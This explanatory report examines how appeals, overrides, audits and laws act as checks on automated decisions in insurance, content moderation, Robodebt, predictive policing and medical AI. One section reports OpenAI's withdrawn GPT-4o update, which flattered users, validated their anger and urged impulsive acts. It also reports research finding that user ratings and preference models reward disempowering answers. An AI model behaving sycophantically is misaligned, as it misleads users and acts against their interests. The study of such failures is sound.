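KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) has the newest figures. In 2025, six large insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and reversed 67% of the non-urgent denials that people appealed. The 12% is an average weighted by enrolment, so it gives a lot of weight to UnitedHealth, which has many members, few requests per member and a high denial rate. It therefore doesn't mean that insurers became much stricter in a year. Insurers had to publish only percentages, so the number of appeals in 2025 is unknown.

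It is also unknown how many of these denials involved AI. Some insurers use it to review requests, but the published figures don't separate those requests from the rest.

### Content moderation in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets users challenge a platform's decision to remove a post or suspend an account. They can also appeal when a platform leaves up a post they reported, so appeals can correct moderation that is too strict or too lenient.

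Users first complain to the platform. In the first two years of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), they appealed 165 million decisions this way and platforms reversed 30%, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decisions (39.1%) at least in part, according to their own reports, which Maynard added up in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of that total.

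Users can then go to an outside body such as Appeals Centre Europe, whose *Transparency Report* (2026) covers April 2025 to March 2026.

| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Overturned after seeing the content | 1,714 |
| Upheld after seeing the content | 1,193 |
| Overturned by default | 7,378 |

When a platform doesn't supply the content, the centre finds for the user by default. These default decisions raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. The higher figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to cooperate, especially over suspended accounts. The centre saw the content in fewer than 150 suspension cases, and it overturned only about 35% of those.

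The centre's decisions aren't binding. It sided with three campaign groups in 68% of their disputes and sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on those disputes. It knows of only a handful that platforms carried out.

Here too, the role of AI in the original decisions is unknown, because these totals combine decisions by software and by people. The centre reports one group of cases in which Slovak hate speech had either passed through automated filters or never been assessed.

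### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose patients appeal 100 of an insurer's 1,000 denials and win 80. The overturn rate is 80%, but even if every appeal reached the right result, the share of all denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Nobody has re-examined the 900 denials that weren't appealed, and the range runs from all of them being right to all of them being wrong.

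If people appeal a share a of decisions and win a share v of their appeals, the share of all decisions that were wrong lies between av and av + (1 − a). For Medicare Advantage in 2024, that means between 9% and 98% of denials were wrong. The width of this range is 1 − a, so it depends only on how many people appeal, not on how many win. The 90% error rate alleged for nH Predict is uncertain for the same reason.

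The overturn rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is often higher than the share of all decisions that were wrong, because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Suppose an insurer issued 1,000 denials, 200 of them wrong, and patients appealed 70 of the wrong denials and 30 of the correct ones. If the insurer reversed all 70 wrong denials and 10 of the 30 correct ones, the overturn rate would be 80%, although only 20% of the denials were wrong.

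But selection can also make the overturn rate too low. The people with the strongest cases may be less likely to appeal because they are the sickest or the least able to deal with forms. If 900 denials were wrong and patients appealed only 80 of those, along with 20 correct ones, an insurer that decided every appeal correctly would again have an overturn rate of 80%.

New evidence makes the figure even harder to interpret. KFF notes that a reversal may mean the insurer should have approved the request at first, or that the request lacked a necessary document. If a doctor forgot to attach a record, the denial was correct given the file but wrong for the patient, and counting it against the software would overstate the software's errors. Ruth's letter was already in her file, so her successful appeal would reveal an AI error. But if the insurer recorded the reason as "new evidence received",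 its engineers would have no reason to look for a fault. A patient who can't find the right document may also lose an appeal against a wrong denial, which would leave the error hidden.

The overturn rate also depends on what happens after reconsideration. In 2025, insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. Neither has the automatic outside review that Medicare Advantage has. The US health department's inspector general has suggested, according to KFF, that the prospect of this review makes Medicare Advantage insurers check their denials more carefully on appeal. A high overturn rate could therefore partly reflect a good appeals process.

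An insurer can narrow the range by having physicians reassess a random sample of the unappealed denials. If they found 10 wrong in a sample of 100, the best estimate would be 90 wrong among all 900. Adding the 80 reversals would bring the estimate to 17% of all denials, with a plausible range of roughly 12% to 24%.

### Robodebt

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, a government department lost hundreds of appeals over the same faulty rule and kept applying it. The scheme used a simple calculation, not machine learning. In GovTech Review's *AI not to blame for Robodebt failures*, the AI researcher Anton van den Hengel describes the scheme as ordinary human decision-making applied at scale. Staff had previously investigated mismatches between tax and benefit records, but the scheme largely removed staff from the process.

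Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. From 2015, the Department of Human Services took people's income over a longer period from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights, and demanded money back if the average was too high for the benefits they had received. Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then had no income and claimed benefits for the next six months. The average over the year was A$1,000 a fortnight, so the student appeared to have earned that much while on benefits. The student then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips from years earlier.

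Robodebt raised 20,000 debts a week, up from about 20,000 a year when staff calculated them by hand. Carney puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people.

Carney, a law professor, was then a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the outside body for benefit disputes. In March 2017 he ruled that this use of averaging was unlawful, and he did so four more times that year. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission that later investigated Robodebt counted 431 cases in which the tribunal wasn't satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate, and 114 in which it accepted averaging. A minister gave Parliament a different figure of 424 adverse cases, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, and Carney counts about 210 rulings against the scheme itself.

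The department lost 79% of these cases, by the Royal Commission's count. That figure understates the problem, because averaging alone couldn't lawfully establish any debt. The commissioner found that the 114 decisions accepting averaging were made without considering the relevant law.

Carney calculates that only one debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. People first had to go through two internal reviews, and the department often avoided or delayed making the formal decision that would have let them apply for outside review.

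A win helped only the person who had appealed. The tribunal heard these cases in private and didn't publish its decisions. The department never appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public and a loss could have invalidated the whole scheme. The Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions".

The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the manager of the department's appeals branch hadn't read a key ruling. She told the Royal Commission that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 of the tribunal's decisions each year. That is about 33 decisions per person, and the branch could have noticed hundreds of cases about averaging without reading every decision.

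Some officials did take the rulings seriously. In 2018, after Carney published an article about the scheme, staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits law, asked a law firm whether averaging was permissible. The firm's draft advice was that it wasn't. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* records that the department paid for this advice but never had it finalised or acted on it.

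Two benefit recipients took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. Within a week of the first application, the Department of Human Services recalculated that person's debt. The Royal Commission found that the department was trying to avoid a court ruling on averaging. In November 2019, after advice from the government's Solicitor-General, the minister announced that the department would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. The court found the second person's debt unlawful later that month, 32 months after Carney's first ruling.

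Several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. Repayments, cancelled debts and compensation came to about A$2.4 billion, including a settlement that the Federal Court approved in June 2026.

### Making appeals a check on the system

An appeal can expose a faulty rule only if people other than the two parties learn about it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended publishing tribunal decisions with important legal conclusions and bringing significant ones to senior officials' attention. Australia's new tribunal can publish anonymised reasons, but by the end of July 2025 it had published only 104 social security decisions. It completed 4,358 social security cases in its first eight and a half months.

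Somebody also has to analyse reversals for patterns. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 70% of platforms' decisions to leave up posts reported as hate speech, and 84% in disputes from one Slovak group, so platforms have a specific place to look for faults. An insurer that grouped its reversals by drug and type of record could discover that its software skips scanned letters, which it couldn't learn from its overall overturn rate. Medicare Advantage insurers don't have to publish reversals by service or explain them, although CMS is testing more detailed reporting and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027.

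Finding a pattern helps other people only if the organisation reopens their cases. Under Robodebt, each person had to appeal separately. Australia's new tribunal must now report systemic problems to ministers and agencies, but Carney points out that nothing guarantees the problems will be fixed. After rulings about how officials assign earnings to benefit periods, Australia suspended recovery of the affected debts, while the UK government refused to change its Universal Credit system after similar rulings, saying that rebuilding it would cost too much. If Ruth's insurer had a duty to reopen similar cases, it would have to search for every denial where its software had skipped a scanned record.

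An organisation can also gain financially from wrong refusals, because losing an appeal may cost it only what it owed in the first place. WISeR's penalty, a lost payment, doesn't apply to wrong refusals that nobody challenges. Suppose an insurer wrongly denies 1,000 treatments that cost $5,000 each, and patients appeal 11.5% of the denials and always win. The insurer pays for 115 treatments and saves $4.4 million on the other 885. A regulator would have to charge it about $38,500 per reversal to cancel out that gain.

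A penalty that large would give the insurer a strong reason to uphold its own wrong denials at reconsideration. Penalising only reversals by an outside body would be safer, because the insurer could then correct its own mistakes without a fine. If the insurer also had to reopen the other 885 cases and pay for the treatments, it would lose most of the gain even without a penalty, although some patients would by then have gone months without treatment.

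## How corrections and ratings change the model

A successful override or appeal changes the decision for one person, but the model stays the same until someone uses the correction to update it and releases the new version.

### From an override to a new version

If Ruth's physician opens the full file, finds the old letter and overrides the denial, the correction must still pass through five steps before the software stops skipping scanned letters.

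| Step | Who must act | How the correction can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Log it | The physician records the override and the reason | The form has no space for a reason |
| Interpret it | An analyst decides whether the software was at fault | The analyst files it as "new evidence received" |
| Turn it into a change | Engineers choose what to alter | They alter something that didn't cause the error |
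| Test the change | Testers compare the new version with the old one | The test cases include no scanned letters |
| Release it | A manager approves the new version | The manager postpones it in favour of other work |

If the insurer bought its software, the overrides are in the insurer's records, but the engineers work for the supplier. The two companies then have to agree on who sends corrections to whom.

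Even a correct override can lead to a bad change in the model. The engineers might add Ruth's case to the training data labeled "approve", the answer the model should have given. But the software never read her letter, so the extracted facts show only one failed drug. Trained on enough cases like hers, the model would approve patients after a single failed drug, which breaks the insurer's rule.

The engineers might instead raise the score required for the software to propose a denial. This would also let through some people who have tried only one drug, and it might not help Ruth, whose denial could have a very high score. She needs the engineers to repair the part of the software that reads scanned pages. They will know that only if the physician recorded where the missing evidence was.

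### Missed errors as confirmed answers

The feedback loop usually treats a reviewer's approval as evidence that the AI was right, so every error reviewers miss becomes a wrong label. The table shows an AI that gets 1,000 of 10,000 cases wrong and, for simplicity, reviewers who never reject a correct output.

| | Reviewers catch 40% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong AI outputs | 1,000 | 1,000 |
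| Overrides in the log | 400 | 200 |
| Error rate according to the log | 4% | 2% |
| Wrong answers that stand as confirmed | 600 | 800 |

If reviewers become less attentive and catch 20% of errors instead of 40%, the error rate in the log will halve. A manager who reads the log may credit the engineers for the drop, or cut the number of reviewers, although the model has not changed.

The missed errors also distort tests of new versions. Suppose the engineers build a perfect model and compare it with the old one on the 10,000 reviewed cases, using labels from reviewers who catch 40% of errors. The old model disagrees with the labels on the 400 cases that reviewers corrected, so it appears to be wrong 4% of the time. The perfect model disagrees with them on the 600 errors that reviewers approved, so it appears to be wrong 6% of the time. The engineers would keep the old model, and they would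 make this mistake whenever reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors.

False overrides make the labels even worse. If the reviewers who catch 40% of errors also reject 5% of the 9,000 correct outputs, they add 450 false overrides to the log, and more than half of its 850 overrides are wrong. If the only options are to approve or deny, the labels from the reviewed cases would contain 1,050 wrong answers, 50 more than the AI's original outputs.

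Wrong labels do less harm when they are random, because a model trained on enough cases can average them out. But reviewers and software often miss the same things. If neither reads scanned letters, thousands of files like Ruth's will carry the label "correctly denied", and retraining will reinforce the model's tendency to wrongly deny such cases.

The insurer could partly remedy this by treating an approval as a label only when the physician opened the relevant documents or a second physician independently reached the same answer. Many cases would then have no label, which is usually better than a wrong one but can cause other problems.

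### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some labels are missing because of the decision itself. An employer learns how well people do a job only if it hires them, and researchers learn whether prisoners reoffend only if the prisoners are released (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*). These are called selective labels, and they leave a gap in the data even when every record is accurate.

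Suppose an employer uses software to choose 100 people from 1,000 applicants, and 80 of those chosen do well. The employer knows that 20 of the choices were mistakes but can't tell how many of the 900 rejected applicants would have done well. If the software rejects everyone with a two-year gap in their career, the employer will never see such a person succeed. A new version trained on the employer's staff will probably reject these applicants too.

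Medical AI has a similar problem with thyroid nodules, which are lumps in a gland in the neck. Examining a nodule under a microscope after surgery can establish what it was, but most nodules are benign and many people never need an operation. Li and Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, warn that datasets limited to patients with a full set of tests may leave out low-risk nodules. Those nodules matter most for a tool meant to spare people a biopsy.

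An organisation can learn some of the missing outcomes by reversing a few randomly chosen decisions. An insurer could pay for a small random sample of borderline treatments it would normally refuse, and see which patients improve. It couldn't ethically do this with a drug that doctors considered dangerous. A blind audit can't supply the missing outcomes, because auditors can judge whether Ruth met the insurer's rule but not whether the drug would have helped her.

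### The loop in predictive policing

Selective labels are most harmful when a system's predictions determine where its next data comes from. Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols. Officers find crime in the places they visit and add it to the records used for the next prediction.

Ensign and colleagues model this process with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. Red balls represent recorded crime in area A, and black balls represent recorded crime in area B. Each day, the colour of a ball drawn at random determines where the officer goes, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in too, so only the area visited that day can gain a ball.

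Say the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on a day in A and an 11% chance on a day in B. Ensign and colleagues want patrols to match each area's share of crime, so B should get 11 out of every 21 visits, or 52.4%. If b is the share of balls that are black, the chance that the next added ball is black is:

0.11b / [0.11b + 0.10(1 − b)]

When half of the balls are black, the chance that the next added ball is black is 52.4%, as it should be. But the extra black balls send the officer to B more often. Once 60% of the balls are black, the chance rises to 62.3%. For every mixture of the two colours, the chance is greater than the current share of black balls, so B's share keeps growing. Ensign and colleagues prove that it approaches 100%, and the officer almost stops visiting A, where crime is nearly as common.

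If the areas have identical crime rates, the outcome depends on the starting records and luck. An urn that starts with one ball of each colour is equally likely to settle on any split.

The researchers also ran the urn model with estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. The busier of two neighbourhoods should have received 56.7% of patrols, but the simulation eventually sent it all of them. They then simulated PredPol, a commercial policing program, with the same estimates. Its predictions varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle on the true ratio.

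Reports from residents can weaken the loop, because people can call the police from places that officers don't visit. Suppose reports and officers' discoveries count equally, and both match the true crime rates. The paper's formula then gives B 53.6% of patrols in the example above, close to the correct 52.4%. Appeals could have a similar effect for an insurer. But real crime reports are less reliable than this example assumes, and PredPol remained prone to runaway feedback in the simulations even with many reports.

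Ensign and colleagues propose adjusting the records before the software uses them. If police spend 90% of their days in A and 10% in B, they will find nine times as much crime in A even if the areas are identical. Discarding 90% of the discoveries from A and 10% of those from B makes the numbers equal. With this change, the proportions in the urn approached the true ratio, and PredPol's predictions fluctuated around it.

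Weighting each record by how rarely officers visit the area has the same effect without discarding data. An insurer that reviews some cases more than others can do this too. If physicians check 90% of infusion-drug denials and 10% of physiotherapy denials, each error they find should count as 1.1 errors for infusion drugs and 10 for physiotherapy.

No weight can recover information about an area that police never visit. The remedy also assumes that officers find crime in proportion to how much there is, and Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that it might not work otherwise. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, the weighted records will still exaggerate crime there.

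### Ratings from users

Developers of chat assistants can't have experts check every conversation, so they also use ratings from the public. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a scoring system gives each one a score, called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic, or too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

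The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and because the changes were made together, it's hard to know how much the ratings contributed.

The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of those tests measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried it and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users' response. Users' approval therefore influenced both the training and the decision to release, so the user trial could miss the same problems as the training.

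OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and spent two days monitoring how people used the model and what they thought of it. By Sunday, it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to test for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when the only evidence was testers' impressions.

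OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Research led by Anthropic helps to explain why such feedback can mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads people to hold false beliefs, adopt value judgements that aren't really their own, or act against their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

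To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment received a higher proportion of thumbs-up ratings than average, for all three kinds of risk.

The results were more mixed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own, and they often expressed regret in these conversations. But approval was above average when users had adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false. Ratings have the same weakness as overrides, because people can't object to an error they haven't noticed.

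This comparison can't establish that users preferred the risky responses, because they rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from other users, and the classifier makes mistakes. But if users had noticed and disliked this behaviour, their ratings should have been lower.

The problem can also carry over into training. Developers often train a "preference model" to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its predictions as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to elicit disempowering answers. It had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, but sometimes scored the disempowering ones higher.

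Developers could ask people to rate advice again a week later, when they know how it turned out. This should catch some regrets that an immediate rating misses. It won't catch false beliefs that people still hold, so somebody also has to check the answers against the facts.

### How large a blind audit has to be

A blind audit sample gives the insurer labels that don't depend on what its reviewers noticed. The number of cases it needs depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be. If p is the expected error rate and m is the acceptable margin of error, the usual formula for 95% confidence is:

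sample size = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

Suppose an insurer expects 10% of its AI outputs to be wrong and wants to measure the rate to within 2 percentage points. It needs 1.96² × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.02², or about 865 cases. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take physicians about 144 hours. A margin of 1 point would require four times as many cases. The sample size hardly depends on the total number of decisions, so a large insurer needs to review a smaller share of its decisions than a small one does.

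The same audit can measure the catch rate if the insurer has kept the AI outputs and the reviewers' decisions. The audit should find errors in about 87 of the 865 outputs. If reviewers had caught 35 of those, their catch rate would be 40%, give or take about 10 percentage points. That is precise enough for the next audit to detect a fall to 20%, which would look like an improvement in the model in the ordinary log.

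Auditors make mistakes too. If they misjudge 5% of cases, a true error rate of 10% will look like 14%, because there are many more correct outputs to misjudge than wrong ones. Two auditors could judge each case separately, and a third could settle disagreements. Auditors also need the original documents, not just the AI's summary.

The insurer should keep some audited cases out of the training data and use them to test new versions. The perfect model described above would beat the old one on accurately judged cases.

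### Recording judgements before and after the AI's advice

Most cases won't be in the audit, but the insurer can learn more from them by keeping better logs. For a random sample of cases, it could ask physicians to record a judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation and another afterwards. Judging first didn't improve overall accuracy in the heart-sound experiment, but it does produce a judgement the AI couldn't have influenced.

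| Judgement before | AI recommendation | Decision after | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny | Deny | Deny | The physician independently agreed |
| Approve | Deny | Deny | The AI changed the physician's mind |
| Approve | Deny | Approve | The physician disagreed and overrode the AI |
| Deny | Deny | Approve | The physician found something new |

An ordinary log doesn't show whether a physician who denied a request would have done so anyway or changed their mind after seeing the AI's recommendation. If auditors examine the changed judgements, they can count how often the AI corrected a physician and how often it misled one. A physician's independent agreement with the AI is also a better training label than a signature, although the physician and the AI can still both be wrong for the same reason.

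### Drift monitoring

A large audit takes time, so organisations also need faster signs of trouble. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for advice on monitoring medical AI in September 2025, its examples included detecting changes in a system's inputs and outputs (Newberger, 2025, *Request for Comments*). An insurer could track the share of requests with scanned records (an input) and the share of proposed denials (an output).

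How the data are grouped can determine whether an analyst notices a problem. Suppose the insurer's software normally proposes to deny 10% of 2,000 monthly requests for infusion drugs, or 200. Chance alone typically moves this number by about 13, so the analyst sets an alarm for anything above 240, which is about three times that variation above the usual 200. Then several clinics that send 100 of the requests switch to scanned records, and the software proposes to deny half of their requests. Total denials rise to 240, and the alarm doesn't go off. If the analyst counts requests with scanned records separately, the rise from the usual ten denials to 50 will be obvious.

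An alarm gives auditors a place to look, but they still have to read the files to find out whether the software is wrong. Denials may have risen because more doctors are requesting the drug before trying cheaper ones. The software can also be wrong when the denial rate is steady. If it has skipped scanned letters since its first day, that error produces no change to detect.

### Authority to withdraw a system

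Monitoring helps only if somebody can act on the results. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) reports a talk by Marcus Schabacker, head of the healthcare safety nonprofit ECRI. He urged hospitals to decide who has the authority to intervene before introducing an AI tool. The article distinguishes three decisions that need someone responsible for them: overriding the system immediately, suspending it across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

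The organisation also needs an alternative it can switch to. OpenAI could act within days because it still had the previous version of GPT-4o. If Ruth's insurer suspends its software for infusion drugs, it needs enough physicians to handle the requests. Otherwise, the manager has to choose between known errors and a growing backlog, and may decide to wait for more evidence.

It would help to agree in advance on when to suspend the software. The insurer could, for example, commit to suspending it for any type of request where an audit finds an error rate clearly above 15%. Without that commitment, a manager who sees a bad result can dismiss it as an unusual month.

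### What the FDA expects for medical AI

The FDA regulates AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that reads mammograms. Its main guidance on managing these devices throughout their use is still a draft from January 2025. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is one of the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October.

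In its draft, which is not binding, the FDA asks manufacturers to consider the risks of maintaining a device's performance over time. If users have to monitor the device to keep it safe and effective, the FDA recommends that the labelling describe the tools and how to use them. For software that helps clinicians interpret medical images, the FDA notes that the main evidence usually compares clinicians with and without the device (the person-alone test), but that some devices may also need a test of the AI alone.

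The FDA has finished its guidance on updates, which covers the last steps of the feedback loop. A manufacturer can submit a "predetermined change control plan" describing future changes to its model and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) stresses that it must follow the plan exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* adds that the device must remain safe and effective. Manufacturers can therefore release corrections faster, which makes testing new versions against reliable labels even more important.

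Industry groups told the FDA that the existing quality rules for all medical devices already require manufacturers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and control faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. They argue that the agency should rely on these rules. But people can only complain about errors they notice, and a radiologist who misses the same cancer as the software would not know to report it.

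The FDA can also order a manufacturer to study a device after it goes on sale. However, Paragon Health Institute (2025), a policy research group, reports that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

The FDA is still working out what good monitoring looks like. In August, the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them after release. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that the FDA had given it a contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Schabacker said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to take part, but he gave no timetable.

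There is little public evidence of how often monitoring catches failures in medical AI. HIT Consultant reported in August 2026 that healthcare had no central, standardised way to track how often AI errors reach patients. ECRI has begun to receive reports of such errors through its problem-reporting network, but these depend on somebody noticing the error. The withdrawal of GPT-4o is better documented and shows that monitoring can catch a fault that testing missed, although that fault, excessive flattery, is much easier to notice than a cancer that software failed to mark.

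## What the law accepts as human review

Laws on automated decisions set different tests for human review. Some depend only on whether a person took part. Others require that the person could have changed the result, that the organisation can prove it, or that the person holds a professional licence. If Ruth's physician signs her denial after reading only the AI's summary, the signature might satisfy a licensing rule but fail a rule about what the reviewer must read.

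### Whether a person took part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation can make such decisions only if it needs them for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

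The word "solely" creates a loophole. Article 22 doesn't apply if a person takes part before the decision, so a company could try to avoid it by having a clerk click "confirm". European courts have closed much of this loophole.

In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had made no decision, because the lender chose whether to lend. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the lender could point to its human staff, SCHUFA could say it only supplied the score, and neither would owe the applicant the protections of Article 22 of the GDPR.

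The SCHUFA ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by calling an output a recommendation. But the court set no threshold for how "strongly" a decision must draw on the output. In that case, a low score almost always led to refusal. A lender that departs from the score in a quarter of cases would be much harder to classify.

Earlier that year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's dismissal of several drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the software's warnings, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown what qualifications and knowledge those staff had, and it described their involvement as not much more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the court treated fraud scores and earnings profiles as automated decisions because they affected drivers' work.

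In a simpler and more recent Uber case, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company €824,990,000 in August 2026 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The decisions counted as automated because no human took part, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that the fine is the second-largest under the GDPR. The authority also found a second breach, according to Hennis (2026) in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, because Uber hadn't told drivers that such decisions were being made about them. Uber is appealing, and says that people now take part in these decisions and that drivers can challenge them.

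Hennis also points out that Article 22 applies to the organisation that makes the decision about the person, regardless of who built the software. A supplier can promise to test its product, but it can't provide the human involvement required of its customer. The drivers' remedy was slow, though. They first complained in 2020, and a driver can't earn money through a blocked account.

The UK has loosened its version of the rule. Since February 2026, under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits still apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health records, and would cover a request like Ruth's. A decision counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement"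 in it, and an organisation judging this must consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

This change reduces the incentive to add a token reviewer, because a British employer can now admit that software rejects applicants and provide the safeguards instead. But it leaves more of the mistakes for the people affected to find, and many of them never appeal.

### Whether the reviewer could change the result

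In 2018 guidance, the EU's data protection regulators require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data, so formal permission to disagree is not enough. The UK's ICO applies a similar standard, including to the hiring managers who only glanced at low-scoring applicants.

California's rules, which apply from 1 January 2027, set three conditions for human review. According to Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, the reviewer must understand what the output means and how to use it, analyse it alongside everything else relevant to the case, and have the power to reach a different result. If the reviewer meets all three conditions, the system falls outside the rules because it hasn't substantially replaced human decision-making. Otherwise, the business must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal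 to a person who can overturn it.

Ruth's physician would have trouble with the second condition. The old letter is relevant information, and someone who reads only a summary hasn't analysed it. (The example is only an illustration, since California's list of covered decisions includes healthcare services but not insurance.)

Less often, the rules also require that the reviewer have enough time and be independent. Colorado's new rules treat both as part of the evidence that a review was real. When someone reconsiders a colleague's decision, independence from that colleague matters too, because a junior employee may hesitate to say that a manager approved a mistake. A reviewer from another department avoids that problem but can still start from the same AI recommendation.

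### Colorado's presumption of influence

Under most of these tests, an employer can claim that its managers think independently, and a rejected applicant has no way to check. Colorado deals with this by making the employer produce evidence.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, covers AI outputs that "materially influence" important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education, insurance, healthcare and public benefits. An output does so if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and affects the outcome. The organisation must then tell people that it uses the system, and explain the system's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against them. They can also ask for a "meaningful human review".

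The law defines this kind of review in unusual detail. The reviewer must have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and must:

- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available,
- have training in how to conduct the review,
- not default to the system's output, and
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

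The first requirement could have saved Ruth because a scanned letter from her old clinic is primary evidence, unlike the AI's summary of her file.

However, the law exempts tools used only to summarise or organise information for human review of administrative work. It also excludes AI that summarises information for a reviewer if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that influences the result. An insurer might therefore try to avoid the law by removing the recommendation to deny and keeping the one-page summary. The physician would still not see the letter, and the summary would still point towards a denial.

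#### A score that the manager has seen

Colorado's attorney general adopted detailed rules in November. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the central rule. If a system produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person, and the employer reviews that output before or during the decision, Colorado presumes that the output materially influenced the result.

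In an example from the rules, a hiring manager reads work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each one's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score. The employer can probably rebut it, but only with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager simply hires the top name on a ranked list, the employer can't rebut the presumption.

Evidence for a rebuttal can include that the decision-maker:

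- independently reviewed substantial information besides the AI output,
- had the time reasonably necessary to do so,
- had the authority and expertise for an independent review, or
- reached a decision that differed from the output.

Colorado can use the time requirement to question an implausible claim of human review. If a manager had three hours for 400 applications, and reading one properly takes five minutes, the manager could have properly read at most 36.

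The last kind of evidence, a record of decisions that differed from the output, is weaker than it looks because it doesn't show whether the changes were correct. Suppose two employers use software that assesses 1,000 applicants and gets 50 wrong. A manager at the first employer finds and corrects all 50 mistakes. A manager at the second overrides 50 assessments at random, which on average corrects two or three mistakes and creates about 47 new ones. Both employers can show 50 changed decisions, but the second has nearly doubled its errors. Good reviewers will rarely disagree with a system that is rarely wrong, so Hennis makes a similar mistake in suggesting that reviewers should disagree often enough to prove that they can.

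Businesses object that the presumption is too broad. An October draft presumed that an output had influenced a decision if the decision-maker had reviewed the output and the outcome was consistent with it. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same answer would trigger the presumption. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argued for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft confused correlation with causation, and warned that it would reduce employers' incentive to conduct human review.

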